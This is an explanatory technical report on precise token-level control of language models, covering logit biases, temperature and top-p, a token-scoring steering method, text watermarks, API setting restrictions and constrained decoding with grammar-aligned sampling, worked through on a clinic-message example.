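# Token-level control of language models and the limits of precise steering

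## How a language model chooses each token, and what precise control means

A large language model generates text one piece, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. People who want a different tone or format can reword their instructions or retrain the model. They can also alter the numbers the model computes during this process, or the final probabilities. These methods are meant to give more precise control than instructions alone. To judge whether they do, we need to understand how the model generates text and define precision in a way we can measure.

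The running example is a request to make an answer slightly more formal without changing its facts or length. A patient asks about a blood test, and the model's draft answer is "The clinic will tell you by Friday if anything looks wrong." A good revision would be "The clinic will inform you by Friday if anything appears abnormal." Both sentences have eleven words and give the same information.

### From text to tokens

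A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Most models get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding, originally a way to compress files. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the string abcababc. The most common adjacent pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. It then replaces dc, now the most common pair, with e, and the string becomes ede. When the procedure runs on a large body of real text, common words get their own tokens and rare words stay split into fragments.

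A typical vocabulary holds 50 to 200 thousand tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). It also explains that, until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because their input consisted of chunks rather than letters. A method that acts on tokens acts on words only indirectly, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. In an example from *Broken Tokens?* (2025), "cat" with the space before it can be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or smaller pieces. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

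### The residual stream

The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as a residual stream: every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update in simplified form:

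$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at one token position as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention term, $a^{(\ell)}$, brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens. The MLP term, $m^{(\ell)}$, is the output of a small neural network that processes each position separately. Real layers also rescale the vectors, which the formula leaves out. The intermediate numbers the model computes are called its activations.

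Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which could predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a model with layers, attention carries everything else that bears on the next word to the last position, including the patient's question and any instruction about tone.

Information added to the stream also stays in it until a later layer removes it, so someone can add their own vector (a steering vector) partway through the model and expect it to affect the later layers. But Elhage and colleagues note that a model has far more components writing to the stream than the stream has dimensions, so a direction that carries formality may well carry other things too.

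### From scores to probabilities

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, and gets one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into the next-token distribution, the probabilities of every possible next token given the text so far:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

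where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose the text so far is "The clinic will" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 31.19 after rounding. Dividing each by the sum gives the third column below.

| Token | Logit | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=2$ |
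|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell | 3 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| call | 2 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.276 |
| inform | 1 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| notify | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the two values are. Because the probabilities must sum to one, making "inform" more likely makes at least one other token less likely.

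A decoding method then picks one token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "tell". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after removing unlikely ones. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2, only "tell" and "call" remain, with probabilities rescaled to 0.731 and 0.269, so neither formal verb can be chosen. With p = 0.9, "inform" is also kept, because the first two tokens total only 0.881.

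### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt $x$ and everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

(There are exceptions. Baptista and colleagues describe diffusion language models, which work on an entire sequence at once.)

Each factor depends on all the earlier choices, so changing one token changes every later distribution. Suppose "you" has probability 0.95 after "tell", while after "inform" it has 0.60 and "patients" has 0.30. "Tell you" then has probability 0.644 × 0.95 = 0.61, and "inform patients" has 0.087 × 0.30 = 0.03. Forcing "inform" for its tone raises the probability of "inform patients" from 0.03 to 0.30, and with it the chance that the sentence no longer addresses the person who asked. Small error rates also compound.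 If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only 13% of 200-token answers would have no errors.

The usual measure of how far an intervention moves a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p$ the distribution before and $q$ the distribution after,

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. At temperature 1, two interventions on the clinic sentence could each take 0.20 of probability away from "tell". If one moves it to "inform", the divergence is 0.18. If the other moves it to "call", which promises a phone call the draft never mentioned, the divergence is 0.10. The second edit is worse but has the smaller divergence, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and not whether anyone wanted it.

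Baptista and colleagues show mathematically that the divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token. An average divergence of 0.01 per token, hardly visible at any one step, adds up to 2 over an answer of 200 tokens.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions, which produces the kind of instruction-tuned model used in chat. Some of this further training is next-token prediction on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Some of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people would prefer and subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model's starting point.

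Tuning can change the next-token distribution drastically. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how 15 pairs of base and tuned models choose one number out of 30, using exact probabilities instead of estimates from samples. In one pair, the base model's most likely answer is 17, with probability 0.178, while the tuned model's is 15, with probability 0.993. By the rule about gaps, 15 must lead every rival by almost five logit points, whereas "tell" leads "inform" by two. Picking a number is an unusual task with no right answer, and tuning may not have the same effect on ordinary prose. Still, a nudge that reorders a base model's choices could leave a tuned model's output unchanged.

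Two models are hard to compare fairly on text they generate themselves, because after the first differing token they are continuing different texts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) feeds both models the same text and compares their next-token distributions at each position. It uses a symmetric variant of KL divergence, which stays well defined even when one model gives a token zero probability.

### Where one can intervene

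*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts control methods by where they act on the model: its input, weights, internal state or output. Splitting the output into the logits and the sampling rule gives five places.

| Place | What one changes | On the clinic sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model receives | Add "use a slightly more formal tone" |
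| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Train further on formal answers |
| Activations | The numbers computed while processing this text | Add a direction for formality to the residual stream |
| Logits | The scores of candidate tokens | Add a number to the score of "inform" (a logit bias) |
| Sampling rule | How the model picks from the distribution | Loosen the cut-off so that "inform" stays eligible |

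New weights persist until someone replaces them, while the other four changes last only as long as someone applies them. The five changes also differ in how predictable their effects are. The effect of a changed logit on the next token can be calculated by hand from the softmax formula. A changed activation has to pass through all the remaining layers first, and a changed prompt through every layer, so in practice one has to run the model to see the effect. But formality is a property of the whole answer, so knowing how a changed logit affects the probability of one token, such as "inform", doesn't show how formal the answer will be.

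### Four questions about precision

In the rest of this report, control is precise if the target changes, it changes by the intended amount, nothing else changes, and the effect holds on new prompts.

Sometimes a control is on but has no effect, and the answer still reads "The clinic will tell you by Friday if anything looks wrong." Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call success at producing the intended change "efficacy". Failure is not rare even with plain instructions. When Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked Llama3.1-8B to change the reading difficulty or formality of a text, it returned the text word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases. A test that measured only side effects would give these copies a perfect score, because nothing in the text changed.

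"The clinic shall notify you by Friday should any abnormality present" keeps the facts and the eleven-word length, but the increase in formality is too large to call slight. Testing for the right amount requires a number for "slightly". Chang and colleagues score each attribute of a text from 0 to 1, and their prompts say "slightly" when the requested change is below 0.2 and "much" when it is above 0.5. This makes each text a point and each request an arrow from one point to another.

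Suppose the draft scores 0.40 for formality and 0.50 for length, and the request is to raise formality to 0.50 without changing length. The output scores 0.70 for formality and 0.35 for length. It overshoots the formality target by 0.20 and misses the length target by 0.15, for a total error of $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.25$. Chang and colleagues divide the formality error by the size of the requested change, 0.10, which gives a miscalibration of 2.0. To measure how much of the movement was unrequested, they divide the length error by the total distance between the draft's scores and the output's, 0.335, which gives 0.45.

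*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) asked models for stories at a stated level of formality between 0 and 1. With a single attempt and no examples, the largest model tested, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels picked at random. In longer dialogues, smaller models often overshot the target even after a message stated the requested level and the level they had produced. Part of any such error may come from the scoring, since a neural network scored the formality. Chang and colleagues scored formality with fixed rules based on the mix of parts of speech, so an error of 0.25 on one scale is not comparable with 0.25 on the other.

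The third kind of failure can be as small as one changed word. In "The clinic will inform you on Friday if anything appears abnormal," the tone and length are right, but "by" has become "on", and the patient now expects to wait until Friday. Goyal and Daumé call the absence of such changes specificity. They separate general specificity, which covers fluency and unrelated abilities, from control specificity, which covers properties close to the target. For instance, a model adjusted to stop refusing harmless questions should still refuse dangerous ones. Properties close to the target need the most careful checking. Llama3.3-70B, for example, made texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read.

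A single overall score can hide which question a method failed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, report side effects separately, but to choose the strength of each method they use a combined score that they take from an earlier benchmark. A language model marks each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the target ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the score is the harmonic mean:

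$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A fluent answer gets 1.5 if it is relevant but only partly expresses the target, or if it fully expresses the target but barely relates to the question. Clear expression also scores higher than partial expression, so on a request for *slightly* more formal text, "should any abnormality present" could well score higher than the sentence the patient ought to get.

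Finally, a control that works on the clinic sentence may do nothing to a recipe, or may make the recipe formal but also change the oven temperature. In Cheng and colleagues' formality test, a level of formality counts as controllable only if the model can reach it from at least 90% of starting prompts. Yang and colleagues measure how much their combined score improves on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, then divide the average improvement in the four other languages by the improvement in English. Goyal and Daumé point out that earlier studies of new prompts mostly tested whether the target still changed. They test whether everything else also stays the same, for example by checking that a steered model still refuses dangerous requests when someone disguises them. A formality control could pass the first of these tests and fail the second if it made Spanish answers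 suitably formal but dropped their dates.

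## Changing the scores of chosen tokens

Someone who wants the clinic's answer to contain "inform" can add a logit bias to that token's score. How much the token's probability changes depends on the size of the bias and the token's initial probability.

### What a logit bias does

Let $p$ be a token's probability before the change and $b$ the bias. At temperature 1, adding $b$ to the logit multiplies that token's exponential by $e^b$ and leaves every other exponential alone. The token's odds, which are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, grow by the same factor:

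$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}$$

Setting $b = 2$ multiplies a token's odds by 7.39. A token with probability 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 7.39, so its probability rises to 0.88. A token at 0.01 rises only to 0.07. In the clinic sentence, "inform" rises from 0.087 to 0.414, while "tell" falls from 0.644 to the same level. The probabilities of "call" and "notify" shrink by the same proportion as that of "tell".

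Because the other tokens keep their proportions, the biased distribution is the closest to the original, as measured by KL divergence, of all the distributions that give "inform" a probability of 0.414. The formula can also be solved for the bias that produces a chosen probability. Bringing "inform" to exactly 0.5, for example, requires a bias of 2.35. A logit bias therefore gives precise control over the probability of a single token at a single step.

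A bias that has a negligible effect at each step can have a large effect over a whole answer. Suppose a token has probability 0.0001 at every step. A bias of 2 raises that to 0.00074, and the KL divergence at each step is below 0.001. If the steps are independent, the chance that the token appears at least once in 500 tokens is $1-(1-p)^{500}$, which rises from about 5% to 31%. Real steps are not independent, because a word that has appeared once often becomes more likely to appear again, so these figures are only a rough guide.

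The effect of a bias depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, a bias has no effect until it gives the token the highest score, and "inform" needs a bias of more than two points to overtake "tell". Under sampling, the effect also depends on the temperature. If the software adds the bias before dividing by $\tau$, the bias multiplies the token's odds by $e^{b/\tau}$, so a bias of 2 multiplies them by 55 at temperature 0.5 and by 2.7 at temperature 2. A very large negative bias effectively bans a token, and constrained decoding applies such a ban at each step to every token that would break a required format.

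### Temperature and top-p

Temperature and top-p act on the whole distribution instead of on chosen tokens. Temperature raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/\tau$, so their ranking never changes. A higher temperature makes "inform" more likely, but it does the same for other unlikely tokens, including wrong dates.

The number of tokens top-p removes depends on the temperature. In the clinic example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps two candidates at temperature 0.5, three at temperature 1 and all four at temperature 2.

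The best temperature and top-p values differ between tasks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, found that one model with 8 billion parameters did best on a mathematics contest with temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9, and best on graduate-level science questions with temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.6. They therefore built AutoDeco, which predicts both values for every token. One small neural network predicts the temperature from the model's final vector, and another predicts top-p from that vector and the predicted temperature.

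Nobody knows the correct temperature for a given token, so the researchers trained the two networks on the ordinary task of predicting the next token, with the main model frozen. A hard top-p cut-off blocks this kind of training, because training needs to know how a slightly different cut-off would change the result, and a token is simply in or out. AutoDeco's training uses a soft cut-off instead. It adds up the probabilities from the most likely token down and multiplies each token's probability by

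$$m = e^{-30\,\max(0,\;c-\hat P)}$$

where $c$ is the running total at that token and $\hat P$ is the predicted top-p value. With $\hat P = 0.9$, "inform", where the total reaches 0.968, keeps 13% of its probability before rescaling, and "notify" keeps 5%.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% on four mathematics benchmarks when sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off, and AutoDeco raised that average to 46.1%. The gain on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was only half a point. Across the models and tasks, AutoDeco scored within one point of the best fixed settings that the researchers found by tuning on the test questions.

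Wang and colleagues also noticed that a request for more varied or more certain answers sometimes moved the predicted values in the matching direction. After extra training to make this reliable, a request for low diversity lowered the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and the temperature fell on 99 of 100 test questions. A request for high diversity raised it to 0.82. But a request for no randomness at all, which calls for a temperature near zero, produced only a modest drop. They conclude that the model makes "the correct directional adjustments" without precise, absolute control, and suggest that training the main model together with the two networks might fix this. The extra training may partly explain the imprecision, because it rewarded the model for putting the values in the right order (low below normal, normal below high) and set no numerical targets.

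### Tokens and meanings

A logit bias can control one token exactly, but people usually want to control a word or a meaning. Even a single word has several tokens, because models store it separately with and without a space before it, and with and without a capital letter. A bias on one of these tokens doesn't change the scores of the others. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by how strongly they mark online requests as polite or impolite. "Thanks", "Thank" and "thanks" with a space before it are three of the twelve most polite tokens, and versions of "why" fill three of the top four impolite places. In the paper's ranking for reading level, "However" marks a text as intermediate, while "however" marks it as advanced.

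Some tokens are fragments that many words share. The third most impolite token is the 't that ends "don't", "can't" and "won't", so a bias on it affects all of them. The same text can be split into tokens in many ways, so a model can still write a banned word from smaller pieces.

Even a complete ban on a word may not remove its meaning, because the most likely replacement is sometimes a synonym. If "abnormal" is banned, the model can write "unusual", and the patient reads the same news. In other sentences, the replacement changes the meaning. Banning "tell" redistributes its probability of 0.644 among the remaining candidates in proportion to their existing probabilities, which gives "call" 0.665, "inform" 0.245 and "notify" 0.090. Someone who banned "tell" to get a more formal verb would usually get "call", which promises a phone call.

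A fixed bias also changes a token's score by the same amount in every context. The words "her", "woman", "women" and "black" are among the fifty tokens that An and colleagues found most typical of toxic text, presumably because so much abuse targets women and Black people. Lowering the scores of all fifty to make a model less abusive would also make it worse at writing about a woman's medical history. The non-toxic list includes "government", "million", "percent" and "officials", so a bias toward those tokens would push a text toward news reporting as well as civility.

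### Scores taken from labelled text

The rankings come from a steering method called SWAI, which tries to get round these problems by biasing many tokens a little, and only where they already fit. It starts from texts that people have sorted into classes, such as news articles rewritten at elementary, intermediate and advanced levels. For each token, it compares the odds of meeting that token in the target class with the odds of meeting it in the other classes. Without the small correction that SWAI makes for rare tokens, the score is

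$$s = \log\frac{c_r/(N_r-c_r)}{c_o/(N_o-c_o)}, \qquad z = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1/c_r+1/c_o}}$$

where $c_r$ counts the token in the target class, $N_r$ counts all tokens in that class, and $c_o$ and $N_o$ do the same for the other classes. The division by the square root turns $s$ into a measure of confidence. Take two collections of 10,000 tokens each. A token that appears 60 times in the target collection and 20 times in the other gets $z = 4.3$. One that appears 3 times and once has almost the same ratio but gets only 0.95, because so few sightings could easily be chance.

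While the model writes, SWAI takes the 100 most likely next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest $z$. At temperature 1, this multiplies the odds of choosing from the favoured half by 4.5. If that half held 50% of the probability among the candidates, it now holds 82%. SWAI does not raise the logits of tokens outside the top 100, however typical of the target they are, which keeps out very unsuitable words.

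The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and GPT-4o judged which level each result had reached. With SWAI, 84.5% of texts matched the target, compared with 37.1% with a prompt alone. Three human readers recognised the intended level less often than GPT-4o did, in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones.

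The comparison with prompting is weaker than it looks because the experiments used base models, not instruction-tuned ones, and prompting's 37% is close to the 33% expected from guessing. The result shows that changing token scores can steer a model that barely responds to the request, but not how SWAI compares with prompting an instruction-tuned model, which is the more practical question.

There is better evidence that the scores themselves cause the effect. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they aimed for elementary text but used another level's scores, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. This result also addresses a concern about length, which could have influenced the judge because each reading level had its own maximum. If the judge had been going by length, the wrong scores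 would have made little difference.

Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the bias. It was 64.7% with a bias of 1.0, peaked at 84.5% with 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the fall to tokens that are typical of the target but fit the context less well. Raising the bias from 1.0 to 1.5 changed accuracy by about 20 percentage points, although they call the peak robust. The 84.5% is also the best of four settings tried on the same dataset. The bias will probably need tuning again for a new model or style.

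The method did less well on toxicity. Generating toxic text is a standard test of whether a method can change this attribute at all. The judge rated only 38% of the method's results as toxic, compared with 58% for DExperts, which rescores tokens with two additional trained models. One likely reason is that reading level depends on hundreds of ordinary choices, so a text can reach the target level despite many wrong ones, while a few words in the right place can make a sentence toxic.

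SWAI also always favours 50 tokens, even when far fewer are relevant. In the politeness test, 28% to 36% of the favoured tokens had no score, so the bias on them was arbitrary. The effect on fluency was mixed. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was lower than with prompting for the reading-level texts (8.9 against 12.0) and higher for the politeness texts (25.9 against 18.6).

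These scores don't measure whether the text stayed accurate. In one elementary sample about the Amazon, the model explains that rainforest does not exist only in Africa and continues, "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." The sentence is easy to read, and the judge checked only for that. In the clinic case, a bias toward formal tokens could likewise produce a formal sentence that gives the wrong day.

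### Watermarks

Text watermarks are the clearest success for small nudges spread over many tokens. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text's word choices that lets someone with a secret key estimate how likely it is that a particular model wrote the text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and ordinary sampling chooses between them with a random number. The watermark instead computes that number from a key and the few preceding words. Unlike a fixed logit bias, this method favours "overcast" in some places and "grey" in others, without making either word more common overall.

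A simple rule of this type works as follows (SynthID-Text has a more elaborate one). The key and the preceding words give each candidate $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model picks the candidate with the largest value of

$$r_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

Averaged over many contexts, each candidate wins with exactly its original probability $p_i$. When two candidates each have probability 0.5, the one with the larger $r$ wins. When one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the first almost always wins. For example, if their $r$ values are 0.3 and 0.8, the results are 0.30 and 0.0000000002. A nearly certain choice therefore stays nearly certain and carries hardly any watermark. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word. Code and lightly proofread text carry less of a watermark for the same reason.

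To check a text, a detector recomputes the number $r$ for each token in it. In text written without the key, these numbers average 0.5. Suppose that three tokens in ten in a watermarked text were even choices between two candidates. The larger of two random numbers averages 0.67, so the average over the whole text is 0.55. In 100 tokens, an average that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, the probability is below one in ten million, so watermarks are hard to detect in a short passage and much easier in a long one.

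The watermark works well because it only has to produce a pattern. Any token with a good alternative can contribute, and no particular token has to, so the method can leave alone every choice that affects the facts. The watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. Google DeepMind used watermarked text for part of the traffic to its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic also reports no effect in its internal tests. Companies that use the method ran all of these tests, though Google DeepMind published its work in *Nature*.

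### Which settings users can still change

People who run a model on their own computers can change any of these numbers, but customers of a hosted model can change only what the developer allows. Anthropic now allows much less than it used to. In 2025, it told customers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. It has restricted these settings further in its newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026.

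| Model | What happens if a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | The request fails with an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The request fails with an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The request can fail with an error |

These details come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The error applies only to values other than the default, and Anthropic gives no reason for it in the entries announcing the change. In August 2026 the company also removed all three settings from its Python library. According to the reference documentation for its Ruby library, the restriction on top-p and top-k applies to every model released after Claude Opus 4.6. That documentation lists no logit bias setting for any model. For Claude Opus 5, the release notes name "effort" as the main control. It has five levels, from low to max, and governs how much the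 model thinks, so it cannot be used to favour one word over another.

Some older Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, still let customers change the temperature, top-p and top-k. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text that these models generate with non-default settings may not reliably carry the watermark.

OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, ignores the three settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A customer who lowers the temperature to get more consistent answers receives a normal reply at the default temperature, with no error to show that the setting had no effect.

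## Forcing outputs to obey a format

Suppose the clinic's answer goes to a scheduling program instead of a patient. The program needs a fixed format, such as `{"notify_by": "Friday"}`, and one missing quotation mark can make it fail. A prompt can specify the format, but the model will still give some probability to tokens that break it. Constrained decoding bans those tokens at every step.

### From a grammar to a mask

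A developer describes the format with a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid output and nothing else. For each new token, the decoding software then goes through four steps:

1. It tracks the text so far and finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid output.
2. It masks all other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity.
3. It renormalises, so that the probabilities of the remaining tokens sum to one.
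4. It samples one of those tokens and appends it.

If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token $i$ with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}}$$

and every other token gets zero. Suppose the text so far is `{"notify_by": "` and the grammar requires a weekday next. The model gives "Friday" 0.50, "by" 0.30, "Thursday" 0.10 and various other words, none of them weekdays, 0.10. Masking leaves a total of 0.60, and dividing by that total gives "Friday" 0.83 and "Thursday" 0.17.

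Any output that finishes is valid, because every step leaves a text that can still lead to a valid output, and the software allows the end-of-text token only when the text is already valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves this formally. An output that hits a length limit before it finishes may be invalid. That may be why masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to only 92.2% in the tests reported in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026). The guarantee also covers only the format, so `{"notify_by": "Thursday"}` is valid even though it gives the wrong day.

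### Tokens that cross the grammar's boundaries

A grammar describes sequences of characters, but the model writes tokens, whose boundaries rarely match the grammar's. One token might contain `"}`, which closes both the weekday and the whole object, while another might contain only part of a word. The software therefore adds each candidate token's characters to the text so far and checks whether the result can still lead to a valid output.

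To determine which tokens may come next, a constrained decoder keeps two records. The parser state records the structure of the completed words, and the lexer state records progress within the current word. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with the formula `(bvand s t)`, from a small language for operations on binary numbers. After the model writes the opening bracket, the next word must be an operator. If the next two tokens are "b" and "v", the parser state does not change, because no operator is complete. The lexer state is now "bv", which matches the start of three operators, `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. A token that begins with "a", "l" or "o" may therefore follow, but "x" may not.

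Checking 100,000 tokens this way at every step would be slow, so several tools do much of the work in advance. Speed also depends on how the developer writes the grammar. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars with the same valid outputs produce the same mask. But for software that keeps a record of every possible parse, the work per token can stay constant under one grammar and grow with the square of the text's length under the other.

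### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

Ideally, a format constraint would remove the invalid outputs without changing the relative probabilities of the valid ones. If an unconstrained model would produce one valid output three times as often as another, the constrained model should do the same. Sampling that meets this standard is called grammar-aligned, and masking doesn't meet it.

Özgü and colleagues show why with an example adapted from earlier work. A model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. They were equally likely without the grammar, so each should now have probability 1/17.

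Masking allows either digit first, because each can begin a valid string. The model writes 0 half the time, and the mask then allows only 0s. The model therefore produces 00000 with probability 1/2, more than eight times the correct value. Each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32, about half the correct value.

The same thing happens in any constrained text. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. Masking divides each chosen token's probability by $Z_t$, so a whole valid output $y$ ends up with

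$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

For 00000, $Z_t$ is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so the product is 1/16. Dividing the string's original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, every $Z_t$ is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. Masking therefore most increases the probability of outputs that pass through steps where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

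*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives an example from programming, in which the model needs to call a function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model assigns a probability of 57.4% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.2% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask allows "matrix" because `matrix_power` begins with it. Two tokens later, "rank" has 99.6% of the probability but is forbidden, so the model has to continue with "power". As a result, the model chooses `matrix_power` 57.7% of the time under masking.

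Many systems speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), adding a mask to this process causes the same distortion.

### The exact rule

The correction depends on the success probability $h$, the chance that the text so far, if the model continues it freely, will end up valid. Let $s$ be the text so far and $sv$ the same text with token $v$ added. The chance that the model writes $v$ next and also ends with a valid output is $p(v \mid s)\,h(sv)$. The chance that it ends with a valid output at all is $h(s)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of $v$ given that the output will be valid:

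$$p(v \mid s, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}$$

In the binary example, $h$ is 17/32 before the first digit. After a 0 it is 1/16, because the model must then write four more zeros, and after a 1 it is 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1/16}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}$$

After that 0, the rule gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 × (1/8)/(1/16) = 1, and likewise for the remaining digits, so 00000 gets 1/17 overall. Over a whole output, each $h$ in a numerator cancels with the same $h$ in the next denominator, leaving only division by the initial $h$. This multiplies every valid string's probability by 32/17, which preserves their proportions.

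Alpay and Senturk identify the rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. Masking is equivalent to setting $h$ to 1 for every allowed token. It gives valid outputs the correct relative probabilities only when all the allowed tokens at each step have the same chance of leading to an output that obeys the format.

Computing $h$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens. Sampling can estimate $h$, but if 0.4% of free continuations succeed, one success takes 250 attempts on average. The rule requires such an estimate for every allowed token at every step.

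### Ways to correct the proportions

The simplest fix is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and throws away invalid outputs. The valid outputs then appear in exactly the right proportions, and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the initial $h$, or about two for the binary strings. But when Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 500 test files for the SQLite database, only 2 were valid (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025).

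They propose Markov chain sampling instead, which improves a masked output by repeated rewriting. At each step, the software cuts the current output $w$ at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest under the mask. It then replaces $w$ with the new version $w'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability for an output and $q$ is the probability of proposing one output from the other. The unknown total probability of all valid outputs cancels out of the fraction, so nobody has to compute it.

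In the simplest variant, each step proposes a rewrite of the whole output. For the binary strings, it always accepts a move from 00000 to, say, 10110, because the model gives both strings the same probability but masking proposes 10110 one-sixteenth as often. It accepts the reverse move one time in 16. The share of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step and to 7% after five, close to the correct 5.9%.

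On a set of formula-writing problems, ten steps reduced the KL divergence by a factor of two to five compared with masking, depending on the variant. The researchers also used the SQLite files as starting points for a tool that finds bugs by running as much of a program's code as possible. The tool reached 33.7% of the code's branches with files from the best variant, compared with 28.3% with files generated with masking. The variants that reached more branches matched the model's distribution slightly less closely, so a closer match does not always make the outputs more useful.

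Backtracking corrects the output as the model writes it. In the PyTorch example, once "rank" turns out to be forbidden, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of having started with "matrix", which drops from 60.5% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.5, about 1 in 110, and otherwise goes back and picks another start. On the binary strings, each new dead end lowers the chance of still being on the 0 branch, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17.

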